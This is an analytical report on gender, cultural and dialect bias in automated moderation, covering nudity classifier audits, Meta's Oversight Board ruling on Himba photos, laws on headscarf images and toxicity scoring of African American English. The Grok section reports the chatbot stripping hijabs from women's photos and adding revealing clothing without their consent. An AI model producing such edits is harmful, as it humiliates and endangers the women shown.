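Early nudity filters relied on a proxy cue, although nudity filters should need such cues much less than age filters do, since a photo usually shows whether people are dressed. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that measured what share of a picture's pixels were skin. Lighting and skin colour affected their results, and they could mistake people in bikinis for nudes, especially people with larger bodies. Newer filters learn their cues from examples, and several wrongly flag women more often than men.

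### Three designs

Leu and colleagues tested three classifiers that work in different ways. One of them, NSFW-CNN, is a neural network trained on pictures scraped from the web. It scores each picture in five categories: porn, hentai, sexy, neutral and drawings. Only a porn score above 0.7 counts as a flag.

CLIP-classifier is a small network that turns CLIP's embedding of a picture into a single score. It was trained on about 242,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned web images. The training did not change CLIP itself.

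CLIP-distance is Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which compares pictures with its 17 sexual concepts and so needs no training on labelled pictures.

A bias towards flagging women can enter NSFW-CNN through its labelled examples, CLIP-distance through CLIP's existing associations and the choice of concepts, and CLIP-classifier through both CLIP and the labels. Researchers still use these approaches. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes detectors that add a small network to CLIP or compare embeddings. It also describes one whose score is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something.

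### Harmless pictures of women and men

For their audit, Leu and colleagues used 11,106 pictures from Conceptual Captions and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Annotators had labelled the perceived gender of the people in the pictures, and Leu and colleagues kept only those in which everyone had the same label. They used another 11,685 pictures without people as a control.

Leu and colleagues treated all these pictures as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. They left out sexual images because they knew of no reliable labelled collection and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping them. The audit therefore can't show how much sexual content each classifier misses, and a filter that flagged nothing would have scored perfectly.

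| Share wrongly flagged | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men | No people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

In a sample from Conceptual Captions, CLIP-classifier flagged about 750 pictures of women and 47 of men, although the sample had far more pictures of men. It flagged only one picture without people. A developer who tested the three classifiers only on landscapes and objects would have rated it the best.

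CLIP-distance, by contrast, had almost no gender gap on MSCOCO, where its two rates differed by the equivalent of less than one picture. It uses the same type of CLIP model as CLIP-classifier, so CLIP's embeddings alone probably don't explain the large gap on Conceptual Captions. The examples used to train the small network probably contributed.

Some of the gap may also come from clothing. The rules for collecting Conceptual Captions were fairly loose, and Leu and colleagues mention that some of the pictures have "a more sexually explicit tone". If women in the collection wore revealing clothes more often than men, a filter that responded only to clothing would flag more women. The audit did not match pictures by clothing, so it can't separate this effect from a response to femininity. Still, Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such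 as sports, eating or posing for a camera.

The classifiers flagged few men, and many of those men looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. The classifiers may therefore respond to a feminine appearance, whatever the person's sex. But Leu and colleagues did not count these men or check how many of the unflagged men looked similar, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### Results by age

The audit also compared perceived age groups on Conceptual Captions. Leu and colleagues swap the results of the two CLIP-based classifiers in their text, so the figures below come from their table.

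| Share wrongly flagged | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CLIP-classifier | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| CLIP-distance | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Number of pictures | 745 | 2,535 | 2,980 | 223 |

For NSFW-CNN, the difference between the two youngest groups is about one picture. The patterns are clearer for the other two classifiers. CLIP-classifier flagged people aged 15 to 29 about ten times as often as children, which would make sense if it had learned to associate young women with sexual content. The table does not separate women from men, so it can't confirm this.

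CLIP-distance flagged pictures of children most often. Many of the ones it flagged showed babies in nappies or without clothes, so bare skin was probably one reason. The checker's special-care adjustment may also have contributed by making ordinary family photos easier to flag.

### What the heat maps showed

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to find which parts of a picture raised its score. For the two CLIP-based classifiers they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. If the score tends to fall when the face is hidden, the map marks the face as important. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's influence from the network's internal calculations.

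CLIP-classifier's maps centred on faces in almost every flagged picture. In one, the map marked a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. NSFW-CNN's maps often marked women's faces, hands and people eating. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether NSFW-CNN associated open mouths with sex or was reacting to close-ups with a lot of visible skin.

In pictures of people eating, CLIP-distance's maps marked the food more than the person, and it wrongly flagged some pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts with no person in them. The other two classifiers flagged none of the food-only pictures. One filter could therefore flag a picture of a woman eating a hot dog because of her face, while CLIP-distance flagged it because of the hot dog.

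A heat map shows which parts of a picture affect a classifier's score, but not which features of those parts matter. Suppose hiding a woman's face lowers a picture's score from 0.9 to 0.4. The classifier could be responding to her femininity, her make-up, her youth or the presence of a person. The last explanation is plausible for CLIP-classifier, which almost never flagged a picture without people.

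Leu and colleagues go too far in concluding that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. Their conclusion seems to rest largely on the picture of the woman beside the man, and the maps cover only selected mistakes. Showing that women's faces matter more in general would require comparing these maps with maps of men and of women whom the classifiers did not flag.

### "Racy" scores from commercial services

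The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reported a more direct test of a single cue. Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, posed in long trousers with a bare chest, and Microsoft's image service scored the picture below 22% for "raciness", or sexual suggestiveness. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%. When the bra was beside him instead, the score was 99%.

The bra covered some of his skin, so more bare skin can't explain the higher score. His sex and face stayed the same. Microsoft's classifier had apparently learned to treat a bra as a sign of sexual content, even when nobody was wearing it. The test involved one man and one service, but it isolates the cue better than comparing different people would.

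In another test, Microsoft's tool scored a picture of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men in underwear at 14%. It rated a photo of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, and Google's tool rated the same photo "very likely" to be racy. Both tools also gave high scores to a US National Cancer Institute picture demonstrating a breast examination. Amazon's service labelled that picture "explicit nudity", which may be literally correct, in which case the mistake would come from a platform that treated all nudity as sexual.

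The Guardian also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The women's picture got eight views in an hour and the men's got 655. LinkedIn may have limited the women's post because of a classifier's score, but many other things affect a post's views, and LinkedIn did not confirm this.

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women. The Guardian's journalists tested hundreds of photos but did not publish an error rate for each sex, so their examples can't show whether the rate is higher for women. Some of the work dates from 2021, and the services have probably changed a lot since then.

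### Nudes in art

If a filter treats femininity as evidence of nudity, femininity might affect its results less when everyone pictured is nude. Riccio and colleagues provide some evidence. They tested three public classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, 143 contemporary works that social media companies had censored, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

| Share flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
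|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt, female nudes | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt, male nudes | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both about equally. These gaps are much smaller than CLIP-classifier's gap on Conceptual Captions. This may be because femininity affects a classifier's decision less once it has direct evidence of nudity, but the two studies tested different classifiers, so the comparison is weak evidence.

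Riccio and colleagues made a policy choice when they counted all the art as harmless, since a platform might deliberately ban realistic nudes. Their rates for contemporary art also can't be generalised to all contemporary art, because the sample contains only works that platforms had already removed.

Style also made a difference. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 nudes by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. This may be because she painted bodies much more realistically than he did.

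After further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography, each classifier still flagged about 40% of the censored contemporary art. Private Detector's rate had nearly doubled.

The researchers had more success with CLIP. They compared each picture with phrases for pornography and phrases for art, such as "Nude Portraiture", and chose the closer group. This reduced the share of censored art wrongly flagged to about 15%, but missed about 17% of the pornography. Stable Diffusion's checker has no harmless alternatives to compare against, so it can measure how much a doughnut resembles something sexual, but not whether it looks more like food.

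### When the generator adds the skin

Sometimes a filter correctly flags a generated picture as sexual even though the user didn't ask for anything sexual. Developers of image generators often use a reward model, which scores pictures for qualities such as how much people are likely to prefer them. They can use the scores to choose the best of several pictures or to train the generator.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether optimizing for a higher reward changes how image generators depict women and men. An image generator starts from random noise. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and repeatedly adjusted this noise to raise the reward. The prompts described people doing everyday things, such as eating a pizza, holding a book or riding a bike.

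PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, had the strongest effect. On average, the share of pictures that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the NSFW classifier may itself be biased. But they also measured skin with separate software that outlines skin, clothes and hair, and found that PickScore had made the generators draw women in fewer clothes. A biased classifier therefore can't be the whole explanation.

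A user who asks for a woman eating pizza could therefore get a refusal because the generator drew her in underwear. The developer would need to fix the generator or its reward model. Making the filter less sensitive to women's faces would not help, since the filter would be responding to the underwear.

### Whether the gap persists

No audit published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how often current commercial image-moderation services wrongly flag images of women and of men, so it is unknown whether the gap the Guardian reported still exists. The closest recent evidence concerns generated images and refused requests.

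Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated 26,400 pictures of women and men with two versions of Stable Diffusion and ran an NSFW detector from 2018 on them. The detector flagged women more often than men in the pictures from both versions. But the generators showed women with more bare skin on the neck, shoulders and chest, whatever trait the prompt specified, so the higher rate could come from the pictures, the detector or both. Results from a 2018 detector are also weak evidence about the services that platforms use now.

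People do not always rate women's pictures as more sexual than men's. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants gave comparatively high NSFW ratings to generated images of men whether the prompts were positive or negative, but to images of women only when the prompts were negative. Running current detectors on the same images would show whether their ratings match the participants'.

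Chatbots have also treated requests about women more strictly. NDTV reported in March 2025 that ChatGPT had drawn "sexy men" for a user but refused to draw "sexy women". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a bug and promised to fix it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarises audits of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash by the researcher Balestri, which found stricter moderation of female-specific than male-specific content. A model can refuse a request because of its wording, before generating an image, so these results don't measure the error rate of an image classifier.

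### Whether femininity is useful evidence

A defender of these filters could argue that sexual pictures on the web show women more often than men, so a woman's face is statistical evidence of sexual content. There is some support for this. Doh and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data included explicit terms. Riccio and colleagues found about four times as many female as male nudes on WikiArt. Journalists for DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* used Google's classifier to find racy pictures of women in Google's search results, reviewed them by hand and reported that the pictures linked to pages that objectify women.

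None of this evidence measures how much more often sexual pictures on the web show women than men. Girrbach and colleagues found that gender imbalances in captioned web pictures carry over into CLIP, but the words they tested do not provide a count of sexual images. It is still plausible that sexual pictures show women more often, so the rest of this discussion considers what would follow if they do.

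Suppose 200 of 10,000 pictures are sexual, and women appear in 80% of the sexual pictures but 40% of the rest.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual pictures | 160 | 40 |
| Harmless pictures | 3,920 | 5,880 |
| Share that is sexual | 3.9% | 0.7% |

A picture of a woman would then be almost six times as likely to be sexual as a picture of a man, but 96% of the pictures of women would still not be sexual. A classifier might reasonably give femininity a little weight if a picture were too blurred to show whether the person was dressed.

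By contrast, a clear photo of a clothed woman eating is unlikely to be sexual. Suppose that 10% of the harmless pictures show a clothed person eating, and that 0.5% of the sexual ones do, perhaps because of a suggestive pose. Among the pictures of women, that gives 392 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 sexual ones, so the chance that such a picture is sexual is about 0.2%. By the rule used for possible minors, flagging it would make sense only if missing a sexual picture were about 490 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Few platforms would accept that ratio for pictures of adults.

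Her sex should contribute even less than 0.2%. A photo that clearly shows her dressed and eating lunch complies with a rule against nudity, however many sexual pictures of other women are on the web. A filter that flags it anyway gives too much weight to her appearance and too little to what the picture shows.

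## Customary toplessness and removed headscarves

In July 2024, Instagram's nudity filter removed a tourist's photo of two bare-chested Himba women. The filter applied its rule correctly, because Instagram's owner, Meta, bans pictures in which a woman's nipples are visible. But Himba women in northern Namibia may go bare-chested, and the Himba don't regard this as sexual or improper. In other communities, a photo of a woman's uncovered hair can put her in danger, and nudity filters aren't designed to flag it.

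### Four posts on Instagram and Facebook

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company. The Board's June 2025 decision, *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women*, covers the tourist's photo and three other posts.

A nudity and pornography classifier removed the photo automatically. The user appealed, and a human reviewer confirmed the removal.

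The second post was a short video of a bare-chested Himba man dancing, with bare-chested women behind him. Meta's rule covers only women's nipples. The classifier flagged the video for human review, but Meta's system gave it low priority and nobody looked at it. When the video attracted more attention, the classifier flagged it again, and this time a reviewer removed it. Another reviewer rejected the user's appeal.

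In the third post, from March 2023, a Brazilian political party shared a picture of bare-chested Yanomami women with text praising the government's efforts against illegal mining on their land. A classifier flagged the post as possible graphic violence, and a reviewer removed it for nudity. The party complained to a personal contact at Meta, whose policy staff restored the post as newsworthy.

In the fourth case, a German newspaper used a photo of a bare-chested woman holding a child to promote an article about a journalist's visit to a Maya village in Mexico. The woman appears to be Karo, from Ethiopia. Two reviewers judged that the photo broke the nudity rule, but it stayed on Facebook after a further review.

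Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra levels of review, covered the party and the newspaper but not the people who posted the Himba pictures. Meta's procedures explain why the outcomes differed, but four hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens.

### An exception that ordinary reviewers could not use

Meta's published rule allows visible female nipples in pictures of breastfeeding or protest. It also allows them in medical pictures with a warning label, and in art and in pictures of famine or war crimes with a label and only for adult viewers. The rule does not mention customary dress.

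Meta also had an unpublished exception for Indigenous nudity. Its internal guidelines let specialist staff keep a picture up if the nudity reflects a group's customs and beliefs and is socially acceptable where the group lives. The specialists consult Meta's regional teams and consider whether the picture could endanger the people in it.

Ordinary reviewers could not apply this exception or the one for newsworthy posts. Meta had not told them to look for posts that might qualify, or allowed them to pass such posts on. The classifier, the first reviewer and the appeal reviewer therefore all applied the same written ban to the Himba photo, so the appeal was unlikely to change the result. Meta acknowledged to the Board that limiting the exceptions to specialists can lead to unequal enforcement. It also said that cultural nudity regularly comes up for special review.

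The Board recommended that Meta publish the exception but leave the final decision to specialists. Ordinary reviewers would use signals such as body paint or ceremonial objects to decide which pictures to send to them. Meta objected that its enforcement technology makes new exceptions difficult, and the Board answered that Meta already has to distinguish protest from other nudity. This is a fair reply, but almost anyone can recognise a protest from a placard, while recognising Himba dress takes some knowledge of the Himba.

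In Meta's *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), the company agreed to restore the Himba posts and remove the Karo picture, as the Board had ordered. The Board's recommendations do not bind Meta, and on 1 August 2025 it listed this one as "Assessing Feasibility" and promised only to explore changes to the published rule. The page still showed that status in May 2026. Meta had not reported a change to the policy itself there, though it may have made one.

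### What the pictures showed about consent

Meta's nudity rule is partly meant to stop people from sharing pictures without the subject's consent. Meta argued that nothing indicated the Himba women had agreed to appear on Instagram, that the people who posted the pictures were not Himba, and that other users might sexualise the women.

The Board found enough signs of consent. In the photo, the women looked directly at the camera from close up, and other photos in the post showed them with the person who posted it. The dance seemed to be a public performance filmed at close range, so the dancers probably knew about the camera. The Board also reasoned that if a people accepts this kind of nudity, Meta should treat that as implicit consent, particularly when members of the community share the picture themselves.

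A woman's looking into the camera strongly suggests that she knew someone was photographing her, but it is poor evidence that she agreed to let strangers see the picture online. The Board accepted that a woman can know about a photograph without agreeing to its publication. Local custom does not fully show that she agreed, because she may be comfortable bare-chested among neighbours and visitors but object to an audience of thousands. But if Meta required proof of consent, it would have to remove most travel and documentary photographs of these communities. The Board's inference is strongest when the women post the pictures themselves and weaker when a tourist does.

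Meta's approach to consent was inconsistent. It assumed that the Karo woman had agreed to publication because a newspaper had used her picture. But it found no sign that the Yanomami women would have agreed, even though they were facing the camera.

The Board split over the Karo picture. The majority wanted it removed because the article was about the Maya, who have no tradition of nudity with cultural or spiritual significance. They thought the newspaper probably knew the woman was not Maya, and that using her picture misrepresented her culture and harmed her privacy and dignity. The minority replied that the Karo accept such nudity, so consent could be presumed. They considered the mix-up a minor mistake made in good faith with an agency photo, and pointed out that the picture didn't affect any Maya person's privacy because it didn't show one.

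The minority's argument is stronger on privacy, since the photo shows no more of the woman's body beside the wrong article than it would beside the right one. The majority makes the better case on dignity, though a corrected caption might have addressed much of the harm. Under the majority's approach, the same photo could be acceptable beside an article about the Karo and unacceptable beside one about the Maya, and a classifier that sees only the picture cannot apply that rule.

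### Classifier error and rule error

A classifier error occurs when a classifier's answer differs from the one the written rule requires. A rule error occurs when the classifier gives the required answer, but the rule doesn't fit the situation or culture. This table applies the distinction to a written ban on nudity and pornography.

| Picture | What the written rule requires | What the classifier does | Type of error |
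|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed woman eating lunch | Allow | Flags it | Classifier error |
| Pornographic picture | Remove | Misses it | Classifier error |
| Bare-chested Himba women | Remove | Flags it | Rule error |
| Woman without her usual headscarf, shared to shame her | Allow | Lets it through | Rule error |

A careful reviewer can help distinguish a faulty rule from a classifier error by applying the written rule to the picture. If the reviewer agrees with the classifier and the result still seems wrong, the problem is in the rule. Reviewers agreed with the classifier about both Himba posts. The graphic violence flag on the Yanomami picture was probably a classifier error, since the Board mentions nothing violent in its description of the picture.

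When a rule is wrong, training a classifier to follow it more accurately can do more harm. Suppose a rule wrongly bans customary toplessness, users post 1,000 pictures of it, and a classifier removes 700. An audit that used the written rule as its standard would count 700 correct removals and 300 misses. If a better classifier removed 900, its measured recall on these pictures would rise from 70% to 90%, and the communities would lose another 200 pictures. The measured false positive rate would not change, because the audit would count the extra removals as correct.

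Whether a rule is wrong depends partly on its purpose. Meta also restricts nudity to protect users who are sensitive to it, and bare breasts may upset them regardless of how the Himba view toplessness. The Board gave this reason less weight than privacy. It cited a UN Human Rights Committee warning that limits on expression to protect morals must not derive from a single tradition. Meta could also protect sensitive users without a ban, since it already puts warning labels and age limits on nudes in art.

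The Himba removals are an imperfect example of a rule error. The written ban was too broad, but Meta had an unpublished exception that could have allowed the posts. Reviewers could not use it, Meta's specialists then interpreted it too narrowly, and the Board found that Meta had misapplied it.

### When uncovered hair is private

The Revenge Porn Helpline's *Culturally Sensitive Cases of Intimate Image Abuse* describes pictures that are ordinary by UK legal standards but deeply private in some communities. Its examples include a woman without her usual head covering in front of people outside her immediate family, and a couple hugging or holding hands. Sharing such a picture can damage a woman's reputation, cause conflict in her family or put her in physical danger.

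SWGfL, the charity that runs the helpline, gives the example of a woman it calls Aaliya. Her former partner used her name and photos to create a fake social media profile. Some photos showed her without culturally appropriate dress, and others showed public displays of affection. He added degrading sexual captions. None of the photos contained nudity or was sexually explicit, so the profile did not meet the legal definition of intimate image abuse.

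In such a case, a classifier could detect uncovered hair, but the picture wouldn't show whether the woman normally covers it or agreed to share the photo. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures of women with uncovered hair show someone who normally wears a headscarf and did not agree to share the picture. A filter that flagged every picture would find all 10, but its precision would be 0.1%. It would also restrict 9,990 pictures of other women because of a dress code they may not follow.

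The Women and Equalities Committee's *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), a June 2025 letter from the chair of the UK parliamentary committee, points out that nobody can identify intimate image abuse from the image alone, because someone also has to establish whether the person consented. A classifier can at least find nude pictures that may need this check, but to find pictures of a woman whose headscarf has been removed, it would also need information about how she usually dresses.

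### Laws on religious and cultural attire

Under the Australian Government's *Online Safety Act 2021* (2021), a picture can be an intimate image if it shows a woman without "particular attire of religious or cultural significance" that she consistently wears in public because of her religious or cultural background. It must also show her in circumstances where "an ordinary reasonable person would reasonably expect to be afforded privacy". The same provision applies to men, so it could protect a Sikh man photographed at home without his turban.

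The privacy condition also applies to the Act's provision on bare breasts. The definition would therefore probably exclude a video of Himba women dancing at a public performance, but would include a secret photo of a woman changing. Meta's written ban has no privacy condition, so it treats the video and the photo alike unless one of its exceptions applies.

The Australian wording still has gaps. It applies to a woman who wears a headscarf whenever she is in public, so it may not cover a photo of a bareheaded woman who wears one to work but not to the gym. A women-only wedding is also harder to judge than a bedroom, because a hundred guests may see the hair of a woman who would never show it to men outside her family.

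The Act covers altered images, so a picture can still meet its definition if software removed the headscarf. But if the original photo was taken in a street, the edited one shows the woman bareheaded in a place where people don't ordinarily expect privacy. A regulator might argue that she could still reasonably expect nobody to see her hair there, though the Act doesn't settle the question.

The Act relies on complaints, so the woman can supply facts that a classifier could not detect. She can complain to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order a platform to remove the picture. The Act requires express, voluntary and informed consent, a much stricter standard than the implicit consent the Oversight Board accepted. She can also object to a picture she previously agreed to share.

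The law in England and Wales has been narrower. In March 2025 it covered nudity, sexual acts and private activities such as using the toilet, according to Osman's *Committee urges ban on possessing photos of Muslim women without hijab*. Worthington describes similar limits but notes that sharing a picture of a woman without her headscarf may still break other laws.

Campaigners and MPs have tried to widen the definition. Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice* describes a proposed 2024 amendment that would have covered pictures of people without the hijab, niqab or other modest clothing they usually wear. In March 2025, the Women and Equalities Committee recommended wording close to Australia's, but with "commonly" wears the attire in place of "consistently". That change could protect a woman who usually wears a headscarf but takes it off at the gym.

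A definition based on attire would still leave out a photo of a couple holding hands. The End Violence Against Women Coalition (2021) argued for covering images that are intimate under a woman's religious or cultural expectations, including when the setting makes them so. This would protect more people but be harder for platforms to apply, because checking for a missing headscarf is easier than learning what a particular family considers shameful.

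SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse* reports that the government wholly or partly rejected 14 of the committee's 19 recommendations, but that total doesn't show whether the one on attire was among them. By April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the government was asking the House of Lords to accept a duty on platforms to take down reported intimate images. The duty would help someone like Aaliya only if the definition of an intimate image covered her photos.

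The US Take It Down Act has a similar gap. It requires platforms to remove non-consensual sexual images within two days of a request, but a picture of a woman in an ordinary dress with her hair uncovered is not usually sexual.

### Image matching

StopNCII, a service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline, helps people block known pictures of themselves. It computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, from the picture and sends the hash to participating platforms, which look for uploads that match.

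This method could suit headscarf pictures well. The woman has already identified the picture as private, so the software only has to recognise that picture. It doesn't need to infer anyone's religion or decide what counts as modest.

However, the service's rules exclude most of these pictures. StopNCII's submission page, *Create Your Case*, accepts pictures that show the person nude, semi-nude (for example, with breasts or genitals covered only by underwear) or in a sexual act. Fake and AI-generated pictures qualify if they meet the same test, but an edit that removes only a woman's headscarf does not meet it.

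Submitting a picture of a woman without her headscarf to StopNCII anyway probably wouldn't help. SWGfL explains that when an upload matches a hash, the platform checks the picture and removes it only if it meets the criteria for an intimate image. Without this check, someone could use the service to suppress an ordinary news photo. Covering headscarf pictures would therefore require changing both StopNCII's eligibility rules and the criteria platforms use for matches.

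Westminster Brief reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, plans to consult on requiring platforms to use matching to detect repeat uploads of intimate images. If the definition of intimate images stays narrow, the requirement could leave out the same pictures.

The helpline's sister service, Report Harmful Content, can ask any of 22 partner platforms to reconsider after the platform has refused or ignored a request, including when the picture is not nude or sexual. But the victim has to find the picture and report it first.

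### Grok's clothing edits

In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photos of women without the women's consent. They could tag Grok in a reply to a photo, and it would post the edited picture publicly. WIRED reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between 6 and 9 January. In about 5% of them, Grok had removed religious or cultural clothing from a woman or added it, according to Tenbarge in *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris*. Saris and modest Islamic clothing were the most common types, and others included burqas and Japanese school uniforms.

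If the 500 images were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 3% and 7%. Tenbarge does not explain how WIRED chose them, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also combines removed and added headscarves. Removing a headscarf exposes something the woman chose to cover, while adding one may mock her or a religion without exposing anything.

In one example, an account with more than 180,000 followers told Grok to remove three women's hijabs and put the women in revealing outfits. Grok produced a picture of them with uncovered hair and partly see-through dresses. Users viewed the picture more than 700,000 times. A filter for sexual content might have caught the dresses, but it would have been much less likely to flag the picture if Grok had removed the hijabs and left the women's long robes unchanged.

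Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who campaigns against online abuse, told WIRED that such edits seemed to be "deliberately skirting the boundaries" of sexual imagery. Some, but not all, were sexualised. X had suspended some of the accounts that posted sexualised edits, but many posts involving religious clothing were still online several days later.

Larger counts from the same period could easily have missed these edits. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted and another to judge whether the images were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that about 65% of Grok's output was sexualised. Both counts measured sexualised images, the abuse that most people were worried about, so an image of a woman bareheaded in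 a long coat would probably have counted as harmless.

### What "revealing clothing" leaves out

X first let only paying users edit pictures with Grok in public replies. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X later stopped Grok's account on the platform from altering photos to show "real people in revealing clothing" for all users worldwide. Grok would also refuse to generate new pictures of real people in such clothing where the law forbids them.

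The block covers the see-through dresses, but a plain reading leaves out an edit that removes a woman's hijab and keeps her otherwise fully dressed. It also leaves out edits that make a picture less revealing, such as adding a burqa or a nun's habit. In a 2024 trend with the same gap, an account called DignifAI used AI to add clothes to photos of women and remove their tattoos without their agreement.

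The wording could also cause over-blocking. A sari often leaves part of the midriff bare, although many women wear one as modest or formal dress. A filter that judged clothing mainly by exposed skin might refuse to show a woman in the sari she plans to wear to a wedding but allow a user to edit out a colleague's headscarf. No published test appears to have measured how X's filter handles either request.

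This table compares how the different rules would apply, judging only from their wording. Other rules, such as those on harassment, might also apply.

| Rule | Topless dancers at a public performance | Photo of a woman at home without her usual headscarf | Edit that removes only a headscarf | Edit that adds a headscarf to mock someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published nudity rule | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
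| Australia's definition of an intimate image | Probably not covered | Covered if she always wears it in public | Depends on the setting | Not covered |
| StopNCII | A dancer could submit it | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| X's block on edits | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not covered | Not covered |

A classifier that checks only the finished picture has to infer from a woman's uncovered hair whether she normally wears a headscarf. An image editor also receives the original photo, in which she is wearing one, and the instruction to remove it. Consent is still unclear, since she might be editing her own photo to see how a new haircut looks. When the request is a public reply on X, the platform can check whether it came from the account that posted the photo. A stranger's request to remove her headscarf is much stronger evidence of abuse than anything about her hair.

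## Dialect and religious words as signs of hate or extremism

In African American English, "his ass" is an ordinary way of saying "him", so "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean the same as "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw, once gave the version with "his ass" a score of 95% and the version with "him" 6%. The example comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which investigates why classifiers mistake this dialect for abuse.

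### How a dialect becomes evidence of abuse

A text classifier learns to treat a word as a sign of abuse if the word is more common in training examples labelled abusive than in the rest. This can happen to dialect words in two ways. Researchers often collect examples by searching for terms associated with hate, so they gather few ordinary conversations in which people use them harmlessly. Annotators who don't know the dialect may also label harmless uses as abusive.

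Sap and colleagues studied two collections of tweets, the first with about 25,000 and the second with about 100,000. The first began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech, and annotators labelled 77% of its tweets offensive. Neither collection recorded the writers' dialects, so the researchers estimated them from vocabulary, using a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

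The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First collection: other tweets wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| First collection: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Second collection: other tweets wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, but it wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets that annotators had not called offensive. Its accuracy and this error rate can both be correct only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of the tweets in that dialect "offensive", so accuracy mostly measured agreement with that label. The true error rate is probably higher, because flagging a harmless tweet that annotators mislabelled as offensive counts as correct.

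The second classifier also missed 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

The bias carried over to other tweets. In a sample of people who had reported their race, the first classifier assigned tweets by African American writers an average 20.0% probability of being "offensive", compared with 13.5% for tweets by White writers. This comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers did not test.

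A reclaimed slur accounted for much of the dialect's link with the label "hateful", but no single word explained the dialect's links with "offensive" and "abusive", so removing one word from the data would not have solved the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. Better labels might not be enough either, since *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models can learn and amplify the link even from perfect annotations.

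### What annotators did when they knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweets with the writer's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" about tweets in African American English.

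| | Tweet only | Likely dialect | Likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

For the second question, only the effect of showing race was statistically significant. The instructions also explained that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which may have caused part of the drop. About three-quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the same tweet can get a different label when annotators know more about its writer, but it doesn't show which label is right.

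### Newer filters and guard models

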